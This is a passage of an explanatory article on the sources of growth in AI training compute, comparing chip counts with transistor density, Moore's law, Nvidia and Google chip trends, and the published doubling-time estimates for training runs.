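# More chips or denser chips: where the growth in AI training compute comes from

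## What is being compared when chip numbers are set against Moore's law?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train one AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, each of which is a single operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. People usually compare such growth with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors, or microscopic switches, on a chip of a given cost or area doubles about every two years.

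A doubling every two years is growth of 1.41× a year, or a factor of 32 over ten years. Training compute growing at 4.4× a year increases by a factor of about 2.7 million in the same time. Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip rather than its speed. Even if every chip had become faster at exactly that pace, something else would have had to supply a further 3.1× every year. Using more chips at once is the obvious candidate, though not the only one.

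### What Moore claimed

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, because they all share one package. Past some point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

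Moore's original claim was about the number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component. This is not quite the same as density, since a larger chip also holds more components. Moore also wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, but he gave no rate for this and speed was not part of the claim. In the same article, he mentioned an alternative to putting more components on each chip, which was that large systems might be cheaper to build "out of smaller functions, which are separately packaged and interconnected". That fairly describes a modern AI cluster, a set of chips connected closely enough to train one model together.

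Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined where the growth had come from in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. He credited a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface, and thought this could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together supplied about 1.5× a year (640 spread over sixteen years), or a doubling in roughly 21 months. This is close to Moore's revised forecast of a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Neither paper gives the eighteen-month doubling time found in many popular accounts.

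*1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of Moore's law, explains the revision somewhat differently, saying that newer data included microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on whether one counts transistors per dollar or per square millimetre. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2011, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising. People using different measures can therefore disagree about the law while agreeing on the facts.

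### Why many chips can share the work

An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes each of its outputs by multiplying every input by an adjustable number called a weight and adding up the products. With N inputs and M outputs, this takes N × M multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2 × N × M floating-point operations (FLOP). In the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, one such layer had 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it took about 8.4 million operations per token (a word or piece of a word). The outputs of a layer don't depend on one another, so thousands of small circuits, on one chip or several, can compute them at the same time.

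Training offers a second way to divide the work. The model runs through a batch of examples, and for each one the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how every weight should change to reduce the error. The program then adds up the gradients from the whole batch and adjusts the weights once, a common practice that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. Because the gradients are simply added together, a developer can give each chip part of the batch and combine the results afterwards. The Transformer's batches held 25,000 tokens, or about 1,250 sequences to divide among the chips at Epoch AI's assumed average of 20 tokens per sequence. But its 300,000 training steps had to run one after another, because each started from the weights produced by the previous step. The chips also have to exchange their sums at every step, which takes time.

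### The compute identity

Four quantities multiply to give the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × per-chip performance × utilisation × training time

Per-chip performance is the peak number of operations per second (FLOP/s) one chip can reach. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a training run achieves.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, has a worked example: ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

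2,500 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A total of 2,500 chip-days could mean 25 chips running for 100 days or 250 chips running for ten. A longer run can therefore substitute for a larger cluster, at least in theory.

Utilisation stays well below 1 because chips wait for data from memory and for each other across the network, and because not every calculation divides evenly among the circuits. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Even with perfect engineering, a developer at 30% could gain at most a factor of about three, because utilisation cannot exceed 1. The other three terms have no such arithmetical ceiling.

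Per-chip performance itself splits further:

per-chip performance = transistor density × chip area × clock speed × operations per transistor per clock cycle

Density times area gives the number of transistors on the chip. Clock speed is the number of working cycles per second, and the Asterisk essay says it has been flat since 2004 for processors in general. The last term depends on circuit design. A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors for things other than arithmetic, so a designer can get more FLOP/s from the same number of transistors by using more of them to multiply matrices.

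Number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number, belongs to that last term too. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore gives about a fourfold gain without any improvement in transistors. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains of this kind had already been made by 2025. Its figure of about 1.6× a year for growth in raw performance per chip since 2015 combines all of these sources.

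Asking whether growth in training compute comes from more transistors or more chips leaves out clock speed, circuit design, number format, utilisation and the length of the run. The two options also overlap, since every additional chip adds transistors. The boundary between them depends partly on packaging. When a manufacturer puts two pieces of silicon into one package and sells it as one chip, the extra silicon appears in the statistics as a faster chip, not a second one.

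### Combining growth rates

Because the terms of the identity multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Doubling times don't, so it is easier to convert them to growth factors first. A doubling time of d months equals a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d), and a yearly growth factor of g equals a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× |
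| 12 months | 2× |
| 9 months | 2.5× |
| 7 months | 3.3× |
| 5.6 months | 4.4× |

If a developer doubles its number of chips every year while per-chip performance rises by 50% a year, its total compute triples each year (2 × 1.5 = 3). The number of chips doubles every 12 months and per-chip performance about every 20.5 months. Total compute doubles about every 7.6 months, which is faster than either because the two growth factors multiply.

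How much of that threefold growth came from more chips? Ordinary percentages get into trouble here. Compute rose by 200%. More chips alone would have raised it by 100%, and better chips alone by 50%, which leaves 50% that belongs to neither, because it arises only when the additional chips are also better ones. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the leftover disappears. The log share of a factor is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms of all the factors:

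- more chips: ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 1.5) = 0.693 / 1.099 ≈ 63%
- better chips: ln 1.5 / (ln 2 + ln 1.5) = 0.405 / 1.099 ≈ 37%

Epoch AI uses the same definition to break down the growth in compute for real training runs, and it attributes about 40% of the growth in the largest runs since 2018 to increases in the number of chips.

The method works just as well on Moore's figures from 1975. About 27% of the growth in components per chip came from larger chips, 31% from finer lines and 42% from cleverness in device and circuit design. Moore saw that the gains from cleverness were about to run out, so he cut his forecast. He would have had no reason to cut it if he had looked only at total growth, which was a very straight line on a logarithmic plot.

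However, a log share only divides the total growth among its factors, so the 37% in the invented example does not mean that compute would have grown 37% less without better chips. If the chips had stayed the same, the developer might have bought more of them, or found the project too expensive and bought fewer.

### One run, one cluster, all the chips in the world

News about "AI compute" can refer to different quantities, and their growth rates are easy to confuse. The compute in a training run is an amount of work, measured in FLOP. The capacity of a cluster is a speed, measured in FLOP/s. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training took two weeks, but the same run would take under two hours on Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built. Colossus is more than 150 times as fast as the cluster originally used, but the run would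 require the same amount of compute.

The world's supply of AI chips is also a capacity figure, and it is far larger than what any developer can use on a single model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Fast growth in the world's supply therefore does not prove that training runs are growing at the same rate.

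Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has become a unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and performance on real workloads can differ.

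Growth in H100-equivalents combines growth in the number of chips with improvement in the chips themselves. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were weaker than an H100. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing capacity doubled because the mix shifted towards more powerful models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 72% of that growth and better chips for 28%.

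The 15 million is a stock, the total capacity sold so far. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales are much larger than old ones. The capacity that manufacturers add in a quarter or a year is a flow. If the flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, but after a surge the two growth rates can differ substantially. For example, if manufacturers sell 1 unit of capacity in the first year, 6 in the second and 15 in the third, sales grow 2.5× in the third year while the stock grows 3.1×, from 7 to 22.

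Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, often repeated, was 3.3× a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. Its headline referred to total available computing capacity (the stock), but Epoch AI had fitted the trend to quarterly sales (the flow) over a period that included the 2023 surge. The estimate is also easy to confuse with another Epoch AI figure, because the record for the largest single AI data centre has been doubling every seven months since August 2024.

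## How much faster has each AI chip become, and how much of that is transistor density?

The peak speed of an AI chip has grown by between 1.2× and 1.6× a year, depending on what one counts. Moore's law, at 1.41× a year, falls in the middle of that range. Denser transistors supplied a good part of the gain, but designers also put more silicon into each package, added circuits that only multiply matrices, and switched to numbers with fewer bits. The share of the gain that came from density depends heavily on the starting year.

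### The measured trends

| What the trend covers | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations, before matrix units and shorter formats | about 1.2× | 6× |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.28× | 12× |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.36× to 1.38× | 22× to 25× |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 1.41× | 32× |
| Raw machine learning performance since 2015 | about 1.6× | 110× |

Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database gives the lowest rate, and treats matrix units and shorter number formats as additional gains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.28× a year for 32-bit arithmetic (90% confidence interval 1.24 to 1.32) and 1.38× for 16-bit arithmetic (1.28 to 1.48). Both rates come from earlier work by Rahman and by Hobbhahn and colleagues. The Hobbhahn study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), covered 47 chips in common use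 between 2010 and 2023. Their speed in a fixed format doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 1.35× a year. A later fit by Epoch AI gives almost the same result, 1.36× at 16 bits. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still gives 1.6×.

Pilz and colleagues also find that performance per chip grew 1.6× a year in the leading clusters, probably because the clusters' owners buy the best chips on sale rather than average ones.

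The data behind the 16-bit trend mix speeds from two kinds of circuits. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second, the speed of its ordinary circuits, but lists its successor, the B200, at 2,200 trillion, the speed of its matrix units. The H100's matrix units reach 990 trillion, so the real gain over the year and a half between the chips was 2.2×, not the seventeenfold gain the listed figures imply. The 1.36× trend therefore probably includes some of the benefit of matrix units, and the speed of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic has probably grown more slowly.

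Another Epoch AI analysis adjusts for number format by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An 8-bit operation then counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip gains nothing merely by doing twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits. Even by this measure, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 (2016), an increase of about 1.8× a year. The choice of chips affects this rate too, since the P100 had no matrix units and the GB300 contains two pieces of silicon.

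### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

Until the early 2000s a smaller transistor was also a faster one, and it used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described the rule in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area. The power each one uses when switching is proportional to

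capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, while the frequency can rise by 1.4, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, which keeps the heat per square millimetre the same. Because they also switch 40% faster, one round of shrinking gave about 2.8 times as many operations per second from the same area.

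This ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not fall much further. At very low voltages, a transistor leaks current even when it is off. If voltage and clock speed stay the same, the next shrink cuts each transistor's power by a factor of only 1.4. With twice as many transistors, the chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre, and a faster clock would increase that further.

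This was a serious loss for ordinary processors, which run most instructions one after another and so gain little from a second set of circuits. It affected AI chips less because they can use extra transistors to do more multiplications at once, but they still have to get rid of the heat. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the power draw of the A100 as 400 watts, the H100 as 700 and the B200 as 1,000. Speed at 16 bits rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200. Work per watt improved nearly threefold, and the remaining factor of 2.5 came from using more power.

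### More silicon in each package

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer. Making the die bigger adds transistors without increasing density, and in 1975 Moore credited larger chips with about a quarter of the growth he had seen. But the machines that print circuits can expose only a little over 800 mm² at once. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the mask that carries the pattern.

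Nvidia had reached the limit on chip size by 2017. The V100 measured 815 mm², according to Nvidia (2024), and its successors, the A100 and H100, measured 826 and 814 mm². Nearly all the transistors added over those five years therefore had to come from higher density.

Nvidia got past the limit with Blackwell, the B200's generation, by putting two dies in one package. A link that carries 10 terabytes per second connects the dies, and programs can treat the pair as a single GPU.

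### Matrix units and shorter numbers

The largest jump in this history came in 2017 and had little to do with transistor size. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) reports a training speed of 120 trillion operations per second for the V100, 12 times the 10 trillion of its predecessor, the P100. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gain was 1.5×.

The V100's specifications show where the rest of the speedup came from. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the chip performs 15.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary circuits and 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its matrix units. Epoch AI lists 31 trillion per second for 16-bit operations on the ordinary circuits. Halving the length of the numbers therefore doubled the speed, and using the matrix units quadrupled it again. Together with the 1.5× from a better chip, the total speedup is 1.5 × 2 × 4 = 12×. In its 2023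 study of a wider range of chips, Epoch AI estimated from limited data that 16-bit numbers and matrix units together gave a roughly tenfold speedup.

A matrix unit is much better at multiplying than a general circuit, mostly because the general circuit spends its energy on other things. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, however much arithmetic the instruction then performs. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the useful work. One matrix instruction performs arithmetic that takes 110 picojoules, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

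Shorter numbers help because the work of multiplying falls faster than the length of the numbers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so numbers half as long need only a quarter as many steps. The area of a multiplier circuit shrinks in much the same way. In Dally's figures, a multiplier for 32-bit decimal numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres and one for 16-bit numbers takes up 1,640, or 4.7 times less. But halving the bits only halves the amount of data that has to move around the chip. That is probably one reason why, as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed of a whole chip rather than quadrupling it.

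Common AI number formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits, so there is little room left to shrink them. A 4-bit format can represent only sixteen different values. If these are evenly spaced, rounding can put a number off by as much as 33%, by Dally's calculation. Spacing them logarithmically reduces the worst error to 9%, so designers can still improve accuracy by choosing the values better.

Nvidia has also doubled the advertised speed of its recent chips with what it calls structured sparsity. If two of every four weights in a model are zero, the chip can skip them. A "sparse" speed rating assumes the chip does this and counts the skipped multiplications, while a "dense" rating counts only those it performs. For its newest chips, Nvidia gives dense figures for training and a sparse one for inference (running a finished model).

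### From the V100 to Rubin

The next comparison holds the type of arithmetic fixed. All five chips have matrix units, and the speeds are dense 16-bit figures.

| Chip | Year | Dies | Transistors (billions) | Total die area (mm²) | Density (millions per mm²) | FLOP/s (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 21 | 815 | 26 | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54 | 826 | 65 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 814 | 98 | 990 |
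| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 208 | about 1,600 | 130 | 2,200 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 | about 1,600 | 210 | 4,000 |
| Growth, V100 to Rubin | | 2× | 16× | 2× | 8× | 32× |

The transistor counts come from Nvidia, including its technical description of Rubin. Rubin's speed comes from Nvidia's specifications, and the speeds of the A100, H100 and B200 are Epoch AI's rounded figures. The die areas for Blackwell and Rubin are less precise. Nvidia says only that Blackwell's two dies together exceed 1,600 mm², and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) estimates around 800 mm² per die for Rubin. The densities for these two chips could therefore easily be off by a few percent.

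The speed of Nvidia's AI chips doubled five times in about nine years, growing about 1.47× per year. Three of the doublings came from transistor density, one from adding a second die, and one from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. On a log scale, density accounts for 60% of the growth and the other two factors for 20% each. Density grew about 1.26× per year, doubling about every three years, while transistors per package grew about 1.36× per year. Over the nine years, transistors per package increased 16-fold, including the doubling from the second die, compared with about 23-fold under a strict Moore's law of doubling every two years.

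At 16-bit precision, the V100 performs about 6,000 operations per second per transistor, and the A100 slightly fewer. The H100 doubled this to about 12,000, and later chips have stayed between 10,000 and 12,000. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 4.0× and the number of transistors rose 4.2×, so better design has not measurably increased 16-bit speed per transistor since 2022.

The 16-bit figures understate the designers' contribution, because they have also been working on shorter formats. The H100 has a dense 8-bit speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second by Dally's figures, and Rubin reaches 17,500 trillion, which is nearly nine times as fast, compared with four times at 16 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's speed, as the rule of thumb would suggest, but more than quadruples Rubin's. A developer who can train in 8 bits has therefore seen much faster growth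 than the table suggests. Pilz and colleagues note that training moved from 32 to 16 bits between 2019 and 2025, but only partly to 8.

Google's chips have improved at a similar rate to Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v2 of 2017 performs 45 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the TPU v6e of 2024 performs 920 trillion. This is growth of 1.54× a year, a little faster than Nvidia's 1.47×.

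### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's own account of where the speed came from gives manufacturing a much smaller part. In the 2023 lecture he traced the inference speed of Nvidia's chips over ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. He divided the thousandfold gain like this:

| Source of the gain | Dally's factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
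| Number formats (32 bits to 8) | about 16× | 40% |
| More complex instructions, including matrix units | about 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | about 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | about 2× | 10% |

This account of Nvidia's work comes from Nvidia itself, which designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, so it has some reason to give design generous credit. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on the company's blog, presents the thousandfold gain as a product of the era after Moore's law, achieved with help from the research team of more than 300 people that Dally leads. The figure is for inference rather than training, and it compares 32-bit operations on the older chip with 8-bit operations on the newer one, with sparsity included. Without sparsity, the gain is about 500×.

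The 2.5× for manufacturing is hard to reconcile with the transistor counts. Density rose 3.8× between the V100 and the H100 alone, which covers only half of Dally's decade, so by process he can't mean the number of transistors per square millimetre. The slides give the factors without a derivation, but they would make sense as an account of energy. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes numbers four times shorter, and the energy needed to multiply them falls roughly with the square of their length, which gives his 16×. The rule of thumb for speed would give 4×. On that reading, the 2.5× is the reduction in energy per operation from the newer process. We would expect density to rise faster than that after the end of Dennard scaling, when transistors kept getting smaller but their power use fell more slowly.

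Another way to divide up the thousandfold gain is to compare the K20X and H100 on 32-bit arithmetic, which both chips can do. Epoch AI lists the K20X at 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the H100 at 67 trillion, a factor of 17, or 1.33× a year. That factor includes all the gains in ordinary arithmetic from density, die area and clock speed. The remaining factor of about 60 came from matrix units, shorter numbers and sparsity. On a log scale, the first factor accounts for 41% of the total gain and the second for 59%.

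Manufacturing accounts for 13% of the growth on Dally's division and at most 41% on this one, whereas density alone accounts for 60% of the growth from the V100 to Rubin. The shares differ mainly because the comparisons start at different points. The two smaller shares cover a period in which Nvidia introduced matrix units and went from 32 bits to 8. The V100 already had matrix units, and the comparison that starts from it stays at 16 bits. A company can add matrix units only once, so later improvements have to come from elsewhere, and at 16 bits most of them have come from more transistors.

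A year later Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the list to the B200 and found a gain of 5,000× in twelve years. He raised the factor for number formats to 32× and the factor for the manufacturing process to 3×, and added a factor of 2 for die size. The chart's units are 8-bit operations, but its B200 figure of 20,000 trillion matches the chip's 4-bit speed elsewhere in the same slides. The 8-bit speed is half that, so the gain at 8 bits is about 2,500×. Dally put the improvement in efficiency at 1,250×. If he means operations per unit of energy, the B200 draws about four times as much power as the chip from twelve years earlier.

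### One chip or two?

The factor of 2 that Dally credits to die size could equally be credited to the number of chips. Nvidia itself has counted both ways. It first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting dies, and said it would keep counting dies from Rubin on. It now sells the rack as the NVL72, counting 72 GPUs of two dies each.

The split between more chips and faster chips depends on whether chips are counted as packages or dies. If a developer replaces 100,000 H100s with 100,000 Rubin packages, its 16-bit computing capacity rises fourfold. By package, the number of chips stays the same and each is four times as fast. By die, the developer has twice as many chips, each twice as fast, so half of the growth on a logarithmic scale comes from having more chips. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, per-chip performance grew 1.42× a year by package and 1.19× a year by die.

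Nvidia plans to ship Rubin Ultra, which has four dies in a package, in the second half of 2027. Its announced peak speed at 4 bits is 100,000 trillion operations per second, exactly twice Rubin's. Performance per package would then double in a year with no improvement in the individual die.

The B200 can reasonably be counted as one chip or two. Its two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second with each other, while the package can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with other GPUs. For a programmer, it behaves much more like one chip than two. But it uses twice as much silicon as a single die, so dies or square millimetres are better units for measuring factory capacity. AMD also put two compute dies in one package, in its MI200 series. Cerebras goes further and leaves the whole wafer uncut, selling 46,225 mm² of silicon as a single device. That is 56 times the area of an A100, but few people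 would call it a 56-fold improvement in chip technology.

Most of the published data count packages. The choice makes little difference before 2024 and a large one afterwards.

### How much further density can go

Transistor density on Nvidia's chips has risen eightfold since 2017, although Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, declared Moore's law finished in 2019. He told reporters at the CES trade show that it used to bring a tenfold gain every five years but now brought a few percent a year, or perhaps a doubling in ten years. If he meant density, he was wrong. But he may have meant speed or cost, since doubling density every two years gives only about a 5.7-fold gain in five years. His claim is stronger for cost, because the decline in cost per transistor stalled around 2011.

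Transistor density growth has slowed. Density rose 2.5× in the three years between the V100 and the A100, but only 3.2×, or about 1.2× a year, in the six years from the A100 to Rubin. It rose only about 1.3× from the H100 to the B200 because TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same process.

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, projected that the smallest useful lines on a chip would shrink from a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 12 nanometres in 2022 to 8 nanometres in 2028, and then stop shrinking. Going from 12 to 8 nanometres makes room for (12/8)² = 2.25 times as many lines and gaps in two dimensions, or 1.14× a year. The limit comes from the transistors, which the roadmap projects will stop working usefully below a certain size, and not from the printing machines. The names of manufacturing processes are misleading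 here, since a "3 nm" process has a half-pitch of 12 nanometres.

People have heard such warnings before. In its 2000 roadmap, the Semiconductor Industry Association called for features to shrink from 180 nanometres to 100 by 2005 and acknowledged that some of the obstacles had no known solution. Over the following two decades, density rose about 300-fold. Over fifty years, the density of leading processes has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, with surprisingly little deviation. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that density growth will soon end. It is weaker evidence that growth will continue for a long time, because Dennard scaling also held for decades and then stopped within a few years.

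Even the pessimistic roadmap leaves some room for denser chips. A rough extrapolation from it gives a limit of about 1 billion transistors per square millimetre before flat scaling ends, nearly five times Rubin's density of about 210 million. At 1.2× a year, Nvidia's chips would reach that limit in the mid-2030s. The real headroom is probably smaller, because a finished chip mixes logic with memory and wiring and rarely averages the best density its process allows.

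According to the roadmap, manufacturers will then stack layers of logic on top of each other. A die with 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick, would be about 4 millimetres tall and could hold around 100 trillion transistors, some 300 times as many as Rubin. Flash memory chips with well over 100 layers are already on sale, but flash cells, unlike logic, are idle most of the time. The heat from all 100 layers of logic would have to leave through the same surface that now cools one. Heat will probably limit stacked logic well before manufacturing does, unless engineers find a way to cool the inside of the stack.

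Memory became hard to shrink before logic did. Each cell of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, stores a bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and how much charge the capacitor can hold depends on its surface area. As cells shrink, the capacitors must become taller and thinner to keep that area, and their height is heading towards 100 times their width. DRAM prices and capacities improved exponentially until about 2010 and have largely stagnated since. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for speed.

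Nvidia has partly made up for this by stacking memory dies and placing more stacks around each processor. The first V100s had 16 gigabytes of memory and could read it at 900 gigabytes per second. Rubin has 288 gigabytes and can read it at 19,200 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth has therefore grown 21-fold, while processing speed has grown 32-fold. The gap matters because fetching a 32-bit number from DRAM takes about 640 picojoules in Dally's table, and multiplying it takes 3.7. Dally expects roughly another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency. In his 2024 talk, he suggested looking for it in better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and did not mention smaller transistors.

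## How did AI training grow from two chips in 2012 to thousands?

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two graphics cards. In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on as many as 16,384 chips, each about 600 times as fast as one of the Toronto cards. Several groups have estimated how quickly training compute doubled in between. Their estimates range from 3.4 months to more than two years, mainly because they looked at different models and periods.

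### Why AlexNet needed two chips

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added the second card for its memory rather than its speed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that their network, AlexNet, did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of a single GTX 580, an Nvidia gaming card that sold for $499 when it came out in 2010. The researchers put half of the network's neurons on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers, which kept communication time acceptable.

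For comparison, they trained a version about half the size on one card. The full network took slightly less time to train than the small one, and its error rate was 1.7% lower. So the second card let them train a bigger model in about the same time. They thought they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and did not mention using more GPUs in that passage.

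### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the growth that followed. They chose fifteen well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. The sample runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from Google's DeepMind, with image classifiers, speech and translation systems, and a program that plays the video game Dota in between. Along the best-fitting line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5× a year. Total growth was more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have given 7-fold growth.

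Some sources give slightly different figures because OpenAI corrected its text. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes the original version, in which compute doubled every 3.5 months and would have grown 12-fold if it had followed Moore's law, doubling every 18 months. The correction did not change the total increase of 300,000×.

OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute only to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size affect the doubling time far less than the choice of systems does. Even if the estimates at the start and end of the period were wrong by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 2.9 and 4.1 months.

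For some of the systems, OpenAI's calculations include the number of chips:

| System | Year | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 2012 | 2 | 5–6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 2014 | 8 | 10 | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| VGG (images) | 2014 | 4 | 15 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2015 | 16 | 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Xception (images) | 2016 | 60 | 30 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
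| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 28 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

The last row is a special case because Google's researchers used the 800 chips to train 12,800 small networks in search of the best design. Each network could train by itself, which is much easier to arrange than having 800 chips work on one model.

OpenAI divided the years into periods by how many chips researchers were using. Before 2012, few researchers trained on GPUs at all. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each with a peak of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s, because few groups had the infrastructure for more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a peak of 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. Using more than that helped little, because dividing a batch of examples among more chips has diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers could make good use of more chips, at least for some applications,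 because they learned to train with much larger batches, took up methods such as architecture search that split easily into separate jobs, and got TPUs and faster links between chips.

If we take the middle of each of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, the number of chips rose about 11-fold from 2012–2014 to 2014–2016, speed per chip 5-fold and training compute 100-fold. Roughly, then, more chips account for about half of the growth, faster chips for about a third, and longer or more efficient runs for the rest. OpenAI published no such split, but it said a main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It gave better hardware a smaller part.

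### Growth before AlexNet

In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the analysis back to the perceptron, a very early neural network from 1959. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. We would expect roughly this pace if researchers kept using about the same number of processors and replaced them with newer ones. OpenAI thought the pace probably reflected both the limits of the machines and how much people were willing to spend. Booms and busts in AI funding had surprisingly little effect on the pace. These older estimates are much rougher, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

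Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a similar rate for the early decades in a much larger collection of 123 systems. They divided the history into three eras:

| Era | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3× |
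| Late 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3× |

In the data, training compute starts growing faster around 2010, two years before AlexNet, with no sudden jump. Researchers had been training neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006. AlexNet is still a convenient starting point for the history of large training runs.

### One trend or two?

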